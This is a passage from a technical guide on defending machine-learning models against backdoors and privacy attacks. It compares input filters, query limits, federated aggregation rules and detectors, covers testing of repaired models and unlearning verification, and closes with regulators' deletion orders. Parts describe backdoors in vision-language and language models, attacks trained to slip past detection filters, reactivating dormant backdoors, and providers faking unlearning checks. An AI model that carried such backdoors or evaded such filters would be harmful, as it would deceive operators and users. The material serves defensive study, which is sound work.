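*IDEA* (2026) tested the method on AI agents that operate graphical interfaces. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it caught 93.7% of the steps that contained a patch trigger, but at most 16.9% of those with any other kind of trigger. Another filter, SCALE-UP, multiplies the pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same. It never raised an alarm in that test, because its scores take only a few values and the threshold was set at the highest one. On speaker recognition, *STEP* (2026) found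 that SCALE-UP did no better than guessing, since audio models usually rescale each recording, which cancels the change in volume. Blending almost perfectly separated clean from triggered recordings when the trigger was a sound added to the recording.

Unbalanced training data can also make a filter wrongly flag more clean samples. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, used SCALE-UP to screen a set of digits for poisoned samples when nine of the ten classes were rare. It wrongly flagged 17.5% of clean samples when the common class was twice as large as the others, and 84.3% when it was 100 times as large. They were screening training data, but a filter on live inputs to such a model could make the same error.

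*DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six filters on vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and use several "attention heads" to decide which patches matter. The table shows the results for two attacks, BadCLIP, which puts the backdoor in the part of the model that represents the image, and TrojViT, which puts it in the final part that chooses a class. The times are for BadCLIP on one graphics card.

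| Filter | BadCLIP caught | BadCLIP false alarms | TrojViT caught | TrojViT false alarms | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo | 99.20% | 39.52% | 55.00% | 51.76% | 1.845 |
| SCALE-UP | 91.84% | 65.03% | 85.00% | 41.98% | 0.070 |
| PatchProc | 86.97% | 26.78% | 87.60% | 21.44% | 0.826 |
| DeDe | 55.12% | 27.97% | 50.20% | 25.80% | 0.103 |
| BackdoorIDS | 93.24% | 16.88% | 5.00% | 10.84% | 0.256 |
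| DetectViT | 100.00% | 0.17% | 90.80% | 5.94% | 0.016 |

TeCo, SCALE-UP and PatchProc alter the image and track the predicted label, so they can't protect a model that answers in free text. DeDe and BackdoorIDS examine the model's representation of the image, which may explain why BackdoorIDS detected almost nothing when the backdoor was in the final part of the model.

DetectViT, the team's own method, examines the model's attention heads. On a clean image, different heads focus on different places. A conspicuous patch draws them all to the same spot, while a faint pattern over the whole image makes some heads focus narrowly and others widely. DetectViT measures both effects and flags an image if either is more than three standard deviations above its average on 128 unrelated clean images. Most of the time listed for it in the table is the model's ordinary run, so the check adds very little.

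If both measurements followed a bell curve, the three-standard-deviation rule would give at most about 0.27% false alarms in total. The rate reached 5.94% when Huang and colleagues set the thresholds with photographs of plants and animals, and 11.81% with photographs of food. An operator should therefore set the thresholds on images like those the service receives, or at least measure false alarms on such images before turning on the filter.

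Huang and colleagues also tested attackers who trained their backdoors to avoid the filter. An attack on LLaVA, a model that describes images in words, escaped detection completely and still succeeded 35% of the time, which contradicts their claim that the two attention effects are "unavoidable fingerprints" of such backdoors. The attack originally succeeded 99% of the time, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success.

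Detection rates can also understate how well a filter works. In *BackdoorIDS* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team, more than half of the triggered images that the filter missed didn't activate the backdoor. The filter added 3.2 seconds to the 9.9 that LLaVA took to answer. *BackdoorIDS* describes this delay as acceptable, but it would be too long for a service that has to react immediately.

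### What false alarms do to a live service

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs a day and its filter wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate ones, or about 10,000. If attackers send 100 triggered inputs that day and the filter catches 95 of them, fewer than one in a hundred blocked inputs is an attack. Checking every blocked input by hand at 30 seconds each would take about 84 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than ten people.

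Most filters in the comparison would block far more legitimate inputs than DetectViT. At the false-alarm rates for BadCLIP, DetectViT would stop 1,700 a day, BackdoorIDS about 169,000, and SCALE-UP about 650,000. TeCo takes 1.845 seconds per image, so at this scale it would keep more than 21 graphics cards busy around the clock if each handled one image at a time.

An operator can save computation by running a fast filter on every input and a slow one only on those the fast one flags. TeCo would need about five hours on one GPU to check 10,000 flagged images. As with removal lists, acting only on inputs that both filters flag reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

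Instead of refusing a flagged input, a service could ask for another photograph, pass the case to a person or use a second model trained on different data. A car has fewer options because it must act on its camera images. At 30 frames a second, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 1,080 false alarms an hour, and the car can't brake for each one.

### Coarser outputs and query limits

Input filters don't help against model inversion, because the attacker's queries need not contain a trigger. The operator can instead restrict what the interface returns and how often anyone can query it. An attacker without the weights can't calculate which change to an image would raise the model's confidence, but he can estimate it by making small changes and comparing the scores returned. If a change raises the confidence from 0.9312 to 0.9316, an interface that rounds to two decimal places returns 0.93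 both times. The attacker then has to make larger changes, which give a less accurate estimate.

Returning only the label hides even more, but the label-only attack mentioned earlier can still work. Rounding or removing confidence scores also deprives honest users of useful information. A doctor, for instance, would want to know whether a model gave a diagnosis a probability of 51% or 99%. The operator's own input filter can still use the full probabilities, which are hidden only from outsiders.

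Query limits slow the search. Suppose the attacker uses an image generator that takes 512 numbers and, at each step, tests a small change to each number. Each step needs 513 queries, including one for the unchanged image, so 200 steps need about 103,000. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, this would take one account 103 days, but 100 accounts could finish in just over a day. More efficient attacks would need fewer queries. Limits are therefore most useful when accounts are hard to obtain. The operator should also watch for groups of accounts that send long series of nearly identical images.

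Coarser outputs should also make it harder to tell which class has lost data, because the user's test in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* relied on small drops in confidence. None of these restrictions protects a model if the attacker already has its weights.

### Limiting suspicious updates in federated learning

A federated server controls how its clients' updates enter the global model, although it has no access to the inputs to their models. It can reject updates that a detector flags, scale down those with unusually large norms, or replace averaging with a rule that gives extreme values less influence.

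The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which Cao and colleagues used in testing FedRecover, treat each weight separately. If $g_{(1)} \leq \dots \leq g_{(n)}$ are the sorted values from $n$ clients for one weight, the median is the middle one. The trimmed mean leaves out the $b$ lowest and the $b$ highest, which gives

$$\frac{1}{n - 2b} \sum_{i=b+1}^{n-b} g_{(i)}$$

Krum looks at whole updates instead of single weights. For a server that expects up to $m$ malicious clients, it gives each update the score

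$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|g_i - g_j\|^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - m - 2$ updates closest to $g_i$. The server applies only the update with the lowest score and ignores all the others.

Suppose a model has one weight and five clients send updates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.4 and 10, the last from an attacker. The ordinary average is 2.19, so the attacker controls the result. The median is 0.25, and the trimmed mean with $b = 1$ is 0.28. With $m = 1$, Krum compares each update with its two nearest neighbours and chooses 0.2.

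The median still moves slightly when attackers take part. Without the malicious update, it would have been 0.225. These small shifts add up across the millions of weights in a real model. An attacker who moves each of 11 million weights by only 0.001, in a direction of their choosing, moves the model a Euclidean distance of 3.3.

All three rules require access to individual updates, so they conflict with secure aggregation. They also discard information from honest clients, especially those with unusual data.

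### What BackFed measured

Dao and colleagues used their BackFed benchmark to test these rules under the same conditions. In their main experiments, 100 clients trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the server picked ten of them at random for each round. The attacker controlled ten of the 100 clients and began after the model had finished its normal training. In the repeated attacks, which lasted 300 rounds, malicious clients poisoned 20 of every 64 training images whenever the server picked them. In the single-round attack, they all took part once and greatly enlarged their updates. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over the last 30 rounds for the repeated attacks.

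| Attack | Average | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch, repeated | 58.2% | 59.5% | 82.6% | 5.1% |
| Optimised patch (A3FL), repeated | 96.9% | 98.9% | 100.0% | 31.9% |
| Generated trigger (IBA), repeated | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Fixed patch, single round | 99.4% | 49.8% | 0.8% | 75.8% |

The median and trimmed mean work best when malicious updates stand out. In the repeated attacks, the updates looked fairly normal, and both rules did no better than the plain average. Krum stopped the repeated fixed-patch attack but failed against the single-round attack, because the enlarged updates were close together and so got low scores. How well each rule protects the server therefore depends on how the attacker behaves.

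IBA's trigger made the model misclassify up to 60% of test images before any client had sent a poisoned update, because the attacker had designed the pattern to resemble natural features of the target class. Even excluding every malicious client wouldn't have brought the attack's success rate to zero.

The choice of aggregation rule mattered more after the attack ended. With plain averaging, the fixed patch's ASR stayed above 50% for another 263 rounds of clean training, compared with 20 rounds with the trimmed mean, six with the median and none with Krum. IBA's ASR stayed above 50% for 299 rounds under all four rules. A backdoor may therefore keep working for hundreds of rounds after an operator excludes the attackers.

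These rules added little computation, as combining the updates took 0.33 to 0.44 seconds a round. But when nobody attacked, they lowered accuracy from 74.8% with plain averaging to 70.8% with the trimmed mean, 68.2% with Krum and 54.1% with the median.

Dao and colleagues also tested detectors meant to reject malicious updates before the server combines them. The table shows the share of malicious updates each detector caught during the fixed-patch attack on CIFAR-10 and on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters grouped by writer. The last column shows the share of honest updates each detector rejected in rounds without an attacker.

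| Detector | Caught, CIFAR-10 | Caught, FEMNIST | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 11.5% | 69.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% | 93.7% | 25.6% |
| RFLBAT | 36.2% | 23.5% | 7.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 26.3% | 0.0% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6% | 42.7% | 99.1% |
| FLDetector | 20.0% | 21.4% | 5.0% |

No detector did well on both datasets. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates, had no false alarms because Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server wouldn't have. Catching most malicious updates wasn't always enough to stop an attack. Multi-Krum rejected 84.5% of the malicious updates in the A3FL attack on CIFAR-10, but the attack success rate was still 60.5%.

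### Why a single kind of defence leaves a gap

The attackers in BackFed didn't know which defence the server used. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows the server's rule and its settings, and who sees every honest update before sending a malicious one. Few real attackers would know so much, but a defence that withstands this one doesn't depend on keeping its rule or settings secret.

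Fenaux and colleagues explain why defences fail in terms of the distance $\delta$ between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Outlier detectors and rules such as the median and Krum, which they call the anvil, stop updates that stand out, so these defences work when $\delta$ is large. A repair such as fine-tuning on clean data, which they call the hammer, can erase a weakly planted backdoor but would have to damage the model to erase a strong one, so it works when $\delta$ is small.

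An attacker who faces only a detector or only fine-tuning can choose a distance $\delta$ that defeats it. If the detector rejects every update with $\delta$ above 5, he can send updates at 4.9 round after round. If the server relies only on fine-tuning that erases backdoors with $\delta$ below 3, he can send larger updates. Using both defenses still leaves him the range from 3 to 5. That gap closes only if fine-tuning can erase everything the detector lets through. A second detector wouldn't close it, because it also looks for updates that stand out.

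Fenaux and colleagues tested seven defences on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and broke each one using between one and four malicious clients. One was their own fine-tuning method, which limits the size of each training step and failed against a single malicious client. They designed attacks on six more defences but didn't run them, so their claim to have broken 13 goes beyond the evidence.

They then combined each of the other six with their fine-tuning, using 2,000 clean images. The next table shows how many malicious clients it took to raise the ASR above 50%. The ASR and accuracy are for the combined defence, measured with eight malicious clients in cases where eight didn't raise the ASR above 50%.

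| Defence | Clients needed, alone | Clients needed, combined | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.66% | 74.86% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.87% | 76.03% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.51% | 79.56% |
| Limit on update length | 1 | 4 | 67.86% | 83.50% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.73% | 79.11% |
| Repeated median of means | 2 | 2 | 94.26% | 81.18% |

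Three combinations withstood attack and three did not, so pairing the two kinds of defence is not enough by itself. Fenaux and colleagues call the successful three "undefeated" because the ASR stayed below 50%, but few operators would accept a trigger that works 35.51% of the time. Accuracy was also five to ten points below the undefended model's 84.64%. Against ordinary attacks, the same three combinations kept the ASR below 5% in 11 of 12 tests.

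The results support the theory but don't prove it, because a cleverer attack might still succeed. They also show the limits of blocking alone, since every combination that stopped the attacks included fine-tuning, which changes the weights and requires clean data on the server.

### When blocking is enough

Blocking is most useful as a short-term measure on a model that people can reach only through the operator's interface. The operator then sees every input, can change the filter within minutes and can switch the service off if the filter fails. A filter with many false alarms may be tolerable for two days while the model is retrained, though not for a year.

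Filtering is much easier when the trigger is known. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, a text search can find it with very little computation and very few false alarms. The operator should also search for variants with different spacing, capitals or spelling, because these may also activate the backdoor. The guardrail that Shen and colleagues built from proposed triggers works similarly for phrases close to the real one. If tests show that the filter catches every variant that activates the backdoor, it may be a reasonable permanent solution for a model due for replacement soon.

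The operator can't run that test without knowing the trigger. Each general filter assumes something about how triggers behave, and it can do very badly when that assumption is wrong, as the tests above show. Huang and colleagues add that neither their filter nor existing ones can stop a backdoor that responds to natural features of unusual images, because there is no added pattern to find.

Filters also don't protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter. Models that other people build from it may also inherit the backdoor, as the Swedish road-sign classifier did. Huang and colleagues point out that a single poisoned image encoder can pass its backdoor to many models that describe images. An operator who has released such an encoder should withdraw it, tell the people who built on it and publish a repaired version, because a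 filter on the operator's own service doesn't protect their models.

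## Testing the repaired model before it returns to service

An input filter can hold off an attack while the operator repairs the model, but during testing it would hide a failed repair. The operator should switch off input filters and test the exact file that will go into service, after any compression or final round of training. The tests below start with a check of the known trigger, which takes minutes, and end with a further training run. A model that fails an early test can go straight back for repair.

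### Choosing models for comparison

Running a test on the original poisoned model shows whether the test can detect the backdoor. Suppose users reported that a sticker nearly always caused the wrong answer, but the tester's copy of the sticker causes it only 40% of the time on the poisoned model. The tester has probably not reproduced the trigger, so a low attack success rate (ASR) on the repaired model would be weak evidence that the backdoor is gone.

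To judge how many errors are normal, the operator can compare the repaired model with one that never learned from the poisoned data. Full retraining on clean data would produce such a model, but an operator who had the resources to do that would usually deploy the result. The operator can instead use a version from before the poisoned data was introduced or, for a fine-tuned model, repeat only the fine-tuning on clean data.

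If all of these are too expensive or unavailable, the operator can at least test the repair method in a small-scale experiment. The operator trains two small models on perhaps a twentieth of the clean data, with the known poison added for one of them. The operator then repairs the poisoned model by the method used on the full model and compares it with the clean one. The poisoned model's training data should include all the known poison, because the number of poisoned samples can matter more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found in language models. If the poisoned small model still doesn't learn the backdoor, the experiment can't test the repair. Even a good result doesn't show that the full model is clean, since that model may also have learned from poison nobody found.

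### The known trigger and its variants

The tester adds the trigger to new inputs from outside the target class and runs them through the repaired model, along with the flagged training samples. Besides the attack success rate (ASR), the tester should record how often the model labels these inputs correctly, because some repairs only make the trigger produce a different wrong label.

Testers need both figures for each original class as well as overall, because an attacker can build a trigger that works only on inputs from one class. If a model has 100 equally common classes and the trigger works perfectly on just one of them, the overall ASR is only about 1%, which looks like ordinary error.

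The trigger also needs testing in altered forms. For a sticker, these include other sizes, positions, angles and lighting, as well as a photograph of a printed copy. For a phrase, they include changes in spelling, spacing and position in the prompt.

### How many triggered tests are enough

If the true ASR is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent tests produce no success is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

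$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a backdoor attack fails in all $n$ independent tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its attack success rate (ASR) is about $3/n$, because $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3$. Zero successes in 300 tests therefore support a claim that the ASR is below 1%, and zero in 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. Tests with a few successes can still support the same claim, but more tests are needed.

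| Successes | 95% upper bound | Tests needed for "below 1%" | Tests needed for "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.51/n | 1,050 | 10,500 |

The tester has to choose the number of tests in advance, because someone who keeps adding tests until the bound looks good enough will pass bad models more than 5% of the time.

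The tests must also be independent. Ten crops of each of 30 photographs make 300 images, but if the model treats all crops of a photograph alike, they amount to only 30 tests, and the bound is about 10%. Frames from one video and repeated answers to one prompt have the same problem.

Spreading 300 tests over ten variants of the trigger gives 30 tests for each. If one variant still worked 5% of the time, there would be a 21% chance of seeing no successful attacks in its 30 tests. To claim with 95% confidence that all ten variants work less than 1% of the time, the tester needs 300 tests of each, with no successful attacks. The number per variant doesn't rise with the number of variants, because the claim would be wrong only if a variant that works at least 1% of the time had no successes in its own 300 tests, which happens at most about 5% of the time.

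Requiring zero attack successes may be unreasonable when ordinary mistakes also count as successes. In one test by Tran and colleagues, the attack success rate was 2.0% after repair and 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. If each figure came from 1,000 separate images, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.3 to +1.9 percentage points. That range is compatible with either a complete repair or a backdoor that still works on nearly one image in 50.

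### Searching for triggers nobody has reported

The 3/n bound applies only to the trigger tested, on inputs like those in the test. A model that never responds to one trigger in 3,000 tests can still respond to another every time.

Testing random triggers doesn't solve this, because an attacker needs only one phrase that works. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases. If the tester tries 3,000 at random and none works, the bound shows that fewer than 0.1% of all phrases activate a backdoor. Up to 125 billion phrases could still work.

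A directed search has a better chance. For an image classifier, the tester can look for the smallest patch that sends clean images to a chosen class $t$:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta((1-m) \odot x + m \odot \Delta),\, t\big)\right] + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

The mask $m$ marks which pixels to replace, $\Delta$ holds their new values, and the last term keeps the patch small. The tester repeats the search for every class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, it may be the target of a backdoor. Some classes are naturally easy to imitate, so the tester also needs to run the search on the clean model for comparison. For language models, the tester can use Shen and colleagues' methods to propose triggers.

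The tester should run each trigger search on the poisoned model first. If a search misses the known trigger there, finding nothing in the repaired model is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone.

A patch search may miss a faint pattern spread over the whole image. Abad and colleagues found that most published evaluations of defences also used simple, visible patches and rarely used imperceptible triggers or clean-label attacks. When they tested selected defences under harder conditions, the defences performed substantially worse. The test set should therefore include faint patterns, altered frequencies and triggers that vary from one input to the next.

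Past traffic can also help, if the operator can legally keep it. The tester runs old inputs through both the poisoned and the repaired model and inspects those the two classify differently. Some of these differences will be ordinary changes near the border between two classes, but a mark shared by a group of the inputs could be a trigger that someone has already used.

### Accuracy by class and by group

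Overall accuracy on clean data can stay high even if the repaired model does worse on a small class, so the tester should compare the repaired and original models separately for each class and, where possible, for each group of users. In federated learning, clients can run the comparison on their own data and send back only the numbers of right and wrong answers.

Comparing two models' accuracy on a small class requires enough test data from that class. If both models are 90% accurate and each is tested on a different set of 100 images, the difference between their accuracies has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. With 1,000 images each, the margin is about 2.6 points. Testing both models on the same images usually narrows the margin, because the tester can count the images on which only one model is right.

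If the tester checks 100 classes at the 95% level, about five will seem to have changed by chance alone. Retesting the classes that seem to have changed on a second set of images will show which changes are real.

### Repeating the privacy attacks

The tester should run inversion attacks on the repaired model with the same settings, number of steps and public images as the attacks on the original. Otherwise, a worse reconstruction may only mean the attack was weaker. The tester should also have people look at the reconstructed images, since classifiers sometimes match an image to a person it doesn't resemble.

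The 3/n bound also applies here. If reviewers recognise none of 50 randomly chosen people in the attack's reconstructions, up to about 6% of the people in the model could still be recognisable from that attack. The figure doesn't cover stronger attacks.

Membership inference needs a large set of samples that the model never trained on. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, 1,000 such samples produce one false alarm on average, which is too few to set a threshold reliably, while 10,000 produce ten. The test should cover people whose data remains, because deleting other people's data can expose them. If the operator added noise to the original training data, the measure from Pawelczyk and colleagues can detect traces that a standard membership test misses.

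### A short further training run

A repaired model can pass all these tests while still containing a dormant backdoor. To imitate the next planned update, the tester should train a copy of the model on clean data for about as long as that update will take, then measure the attack success rate again.

A harsher test trains a copy of the repaired model on a few triggered samples to see how fast it relearns the backdoor. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) proposes such a test and warns that an attacker may be able to reactivate a dormant backdoor using only queries, so even operators who plan no further training may be at risk.

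*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports such a test on LLaVA, a model that describes images, using 10 to 500 poisoned samples. After fine-pruning or another pruning method, as few as 50 samples restored a high attack success rate (ASR). The ASR rose much more slowly after the paper's own repair, which removes certain directions from the weights. The comparison included the unrepaired model but no model that had never learned the backdoor, so some of the rise could have come from learning the backdoor anew.

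Fine-tuning a clean model on the same triggered samples helps distinguish relearning an old backdoor from learning a new one. Suppose 50 triggered samples raise the attack success rate from 1% to 85% in the repaired model but from 1% to 12% in the clean one. The repaired model has probably kept much of the backdoor. If both reach 12%, the test gives no sign of a remaining backdoor.

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses an idealised form of unlearning as its reference. The paper's own repair came close to it, with an average attack success rate of 12.48% after attempts to reactivate the backdoor. A rival repair, PAM, held up well against three attacks, including BadNets, but not reliably against three others. The tester should therefore use the attack found in the real model. The retrained copies should be deleted afterwards so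 that nobody deploys one by mistake.

### Whether an outsider can check the removal

An operator who wants the repair to work has no reason to cheat on these tests, but a customer, a regulator or a person who has asked for deletion can't be sure the operator is honest. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, assumes that a dishonest provider could alter the training data and the logs, or fine-tune the model just to pass the check.

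In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe two ways to check for such dishonesty. In one, the data owner plants a harmless backdoor in their own samples before training and later tests whether it still works. In the other, the provider records every step of the retraining, and a verifier repeats the steps and confirms that none used the deleted data. They found that a dishonest provider can pass both checks and still keep information from the deleted data.

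*The Measure of Deception* (2025) is more optimistic about training records. It agrees that a provider can forge them, but argues that data suitable for forgery would be extremely rare in realistic datasets, so a forger would have to use very unusual samples. A verifier who examines the data as well as the calculations might notice those samples. Until researchers settle how often forgery works in practice, a replayable record is useful evidence but not proof.

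Using planted backdoors to verify deletion can also mislead a data owner when the operator is removing poison. A detector may flag the owner's marked samples, and the operator may delete only those. The owner's deletion test would then pass even though the rest of their data was still in use.

*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that several output-based checks can indicate successful unlearning while the internal computation behind the original knowledge remains intact. It therefore uses evidence from inside the model, which requires more access than most customers have.

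Cryptography can prove that someone carried out an agreed calculation. *ZK-APEX* (2025) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which confirms a statement without revealing the private data behind it, to show that a particular model went through the agreed unlearning step. The proof does not cover what the resulting model leaks through its outputs. A valid proof could also certify a backdoor repair that was carried out correctly but used an incomplete list of data to remove. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) adds that in federated learning, such methods often cover only small parts of a model or the step that combines updates.

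Another approach, *TrustErase* (2026), relies on a trusted, independent authority to carry out the initial training and hand out secret keys. A user who requests unlearning sends the resulting weights to the authority, which checks both the key and the model's behaviour. The method can't help with a model that somebody else has already trained in the ordinary way.

For most deployed models, the practical option is to give an independent evaluator the weights, the removal list and the test inputs. The evaluator can repeat the tests above and add some that the operator hasn't seen. This makes it much harder to tune the model to a known test, though it can't prove that the model contains no trace of the deleted data.

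### What regulators can require

The main legal orders to delete models concern data, usually personal, that a company had no right to use, so they matter more for model inversion than for an ordinary backdoor.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first ordered a company to delete algorithms in its 2019 settlement with Cambridge Analytica, according to the law firm Mintz. Cambridge Analytica had illegally collected data from Facebook users. In 2021, the FTC's order against the photo company Everalbum covered "any models or algorithms" developed even partly with unlawfully collected user data. Locke Lord (2024), another law firm, describes similar orders against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over biometric data, X-Mode Social over location data and Avast over browsing data.

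Wording this broad seems to cover a model later repaired by approximate unlearning, because the company still developed it partly with the data. Retraining from scratch without the data is much safer. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* reports that other enforcers and litigants have started to seek the same remedy, and that the remedy's scope has expanded beyond models built on unlawfully collected data.

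The FTC's use of these orders has become less certain. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs the agency to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. In March 2026, the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million user photographs to the facial-recognition company Clarifai. The settlement prohibited misleading statements about privacy, and Mondaq's *FTC's OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return To Section 5 Deception Complaints* interprets this as a turn away from the previous administration's approach. A former FTC official complained in The New Republic's *Trump’s FTC Settles With Match Over Nightmare Dating App Case* that the agency hadn't ordered Clarifai to delete its trained models.

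Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (April 2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the OKCupid photos and data, and told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted the models trained on them. Both claims rest on the company's word, so outside verification matters.

In Europe, the main guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities. The Opinion is addressed to those authorities, which decide each case. If a company trained a model on personal data unlawfully, an authority may fine the company, restrict the processing or order the company to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, the authority may order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The order must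 be proportionate, and the authority may consider whether the company could correct the problem another way, for example by retraining.

The Opinion also covers companies that deploy a model someone else trained. The authorities should ask whether such a company checked both where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had found a violation.

The General Data Protection Regulation doesn't apply to an anonymous model, meaning one from which the chance of extracting anyone's personal data, directly or through queries, is insignificant given the means people are reasonably likely to use. A company needs evidence to claim this. The European Data Protection Board lists inversion and membership inference among the attacks to test, but warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the test covered. It also allows authorities to expect different levels of testing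 for a public model and one that only employees can use.

Neither the FTC orders described here nor the Opinion accepts approximate unlearning as a substitute for deletion or retraining. The Opinion mentions unlearning and other techniques that attempt to remove personal data only as possible ways to reduce risk. An operator who wants to rely on approximate unlearning should first ask the relevant authority and check for guidance and court rulings issued since December 2024.

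### Records to keep

The EDPB advises authorities to look for records of the risks a company considered, the measures it took, and who tested the model, when and how. If the records don't support a claim of anonymity, an authority may conclude that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. Backdoor repairs need further records.

| Record | Why the operator needs it |
|---|---|
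| Removal list, with the reason for each entry | Another person can check or extend it |
| Poisoned samples, stored away from training data | They are test inputs for later versions |
| Data sources, delivery dates and order of use in training | They show which checkpoints predate an attack |
| Code, settings and random seeds for the repair | An evaluator can repeat it |
| Digital fingerprints of datasets and model files | They show which file passed the tests |
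| Test inputs, number of trials and every result, including failures | A reader can calculate the bounds and see repeated attempts |
| Risk assessments and advice from the data protection officer | They explain the choice of remedy |
| Information given to customers and other deployers | They can replace affected copies and learn of remaining risks |

These records can conflict with a deletion request, because a removal list may contain the data that a person wants erased. The operator can often replace each sample on the list with a fingerprint and a date. A fingerprint can still count as personal data if someone can link it to the person, so the operator should restrict access to it and set a date to delete it.
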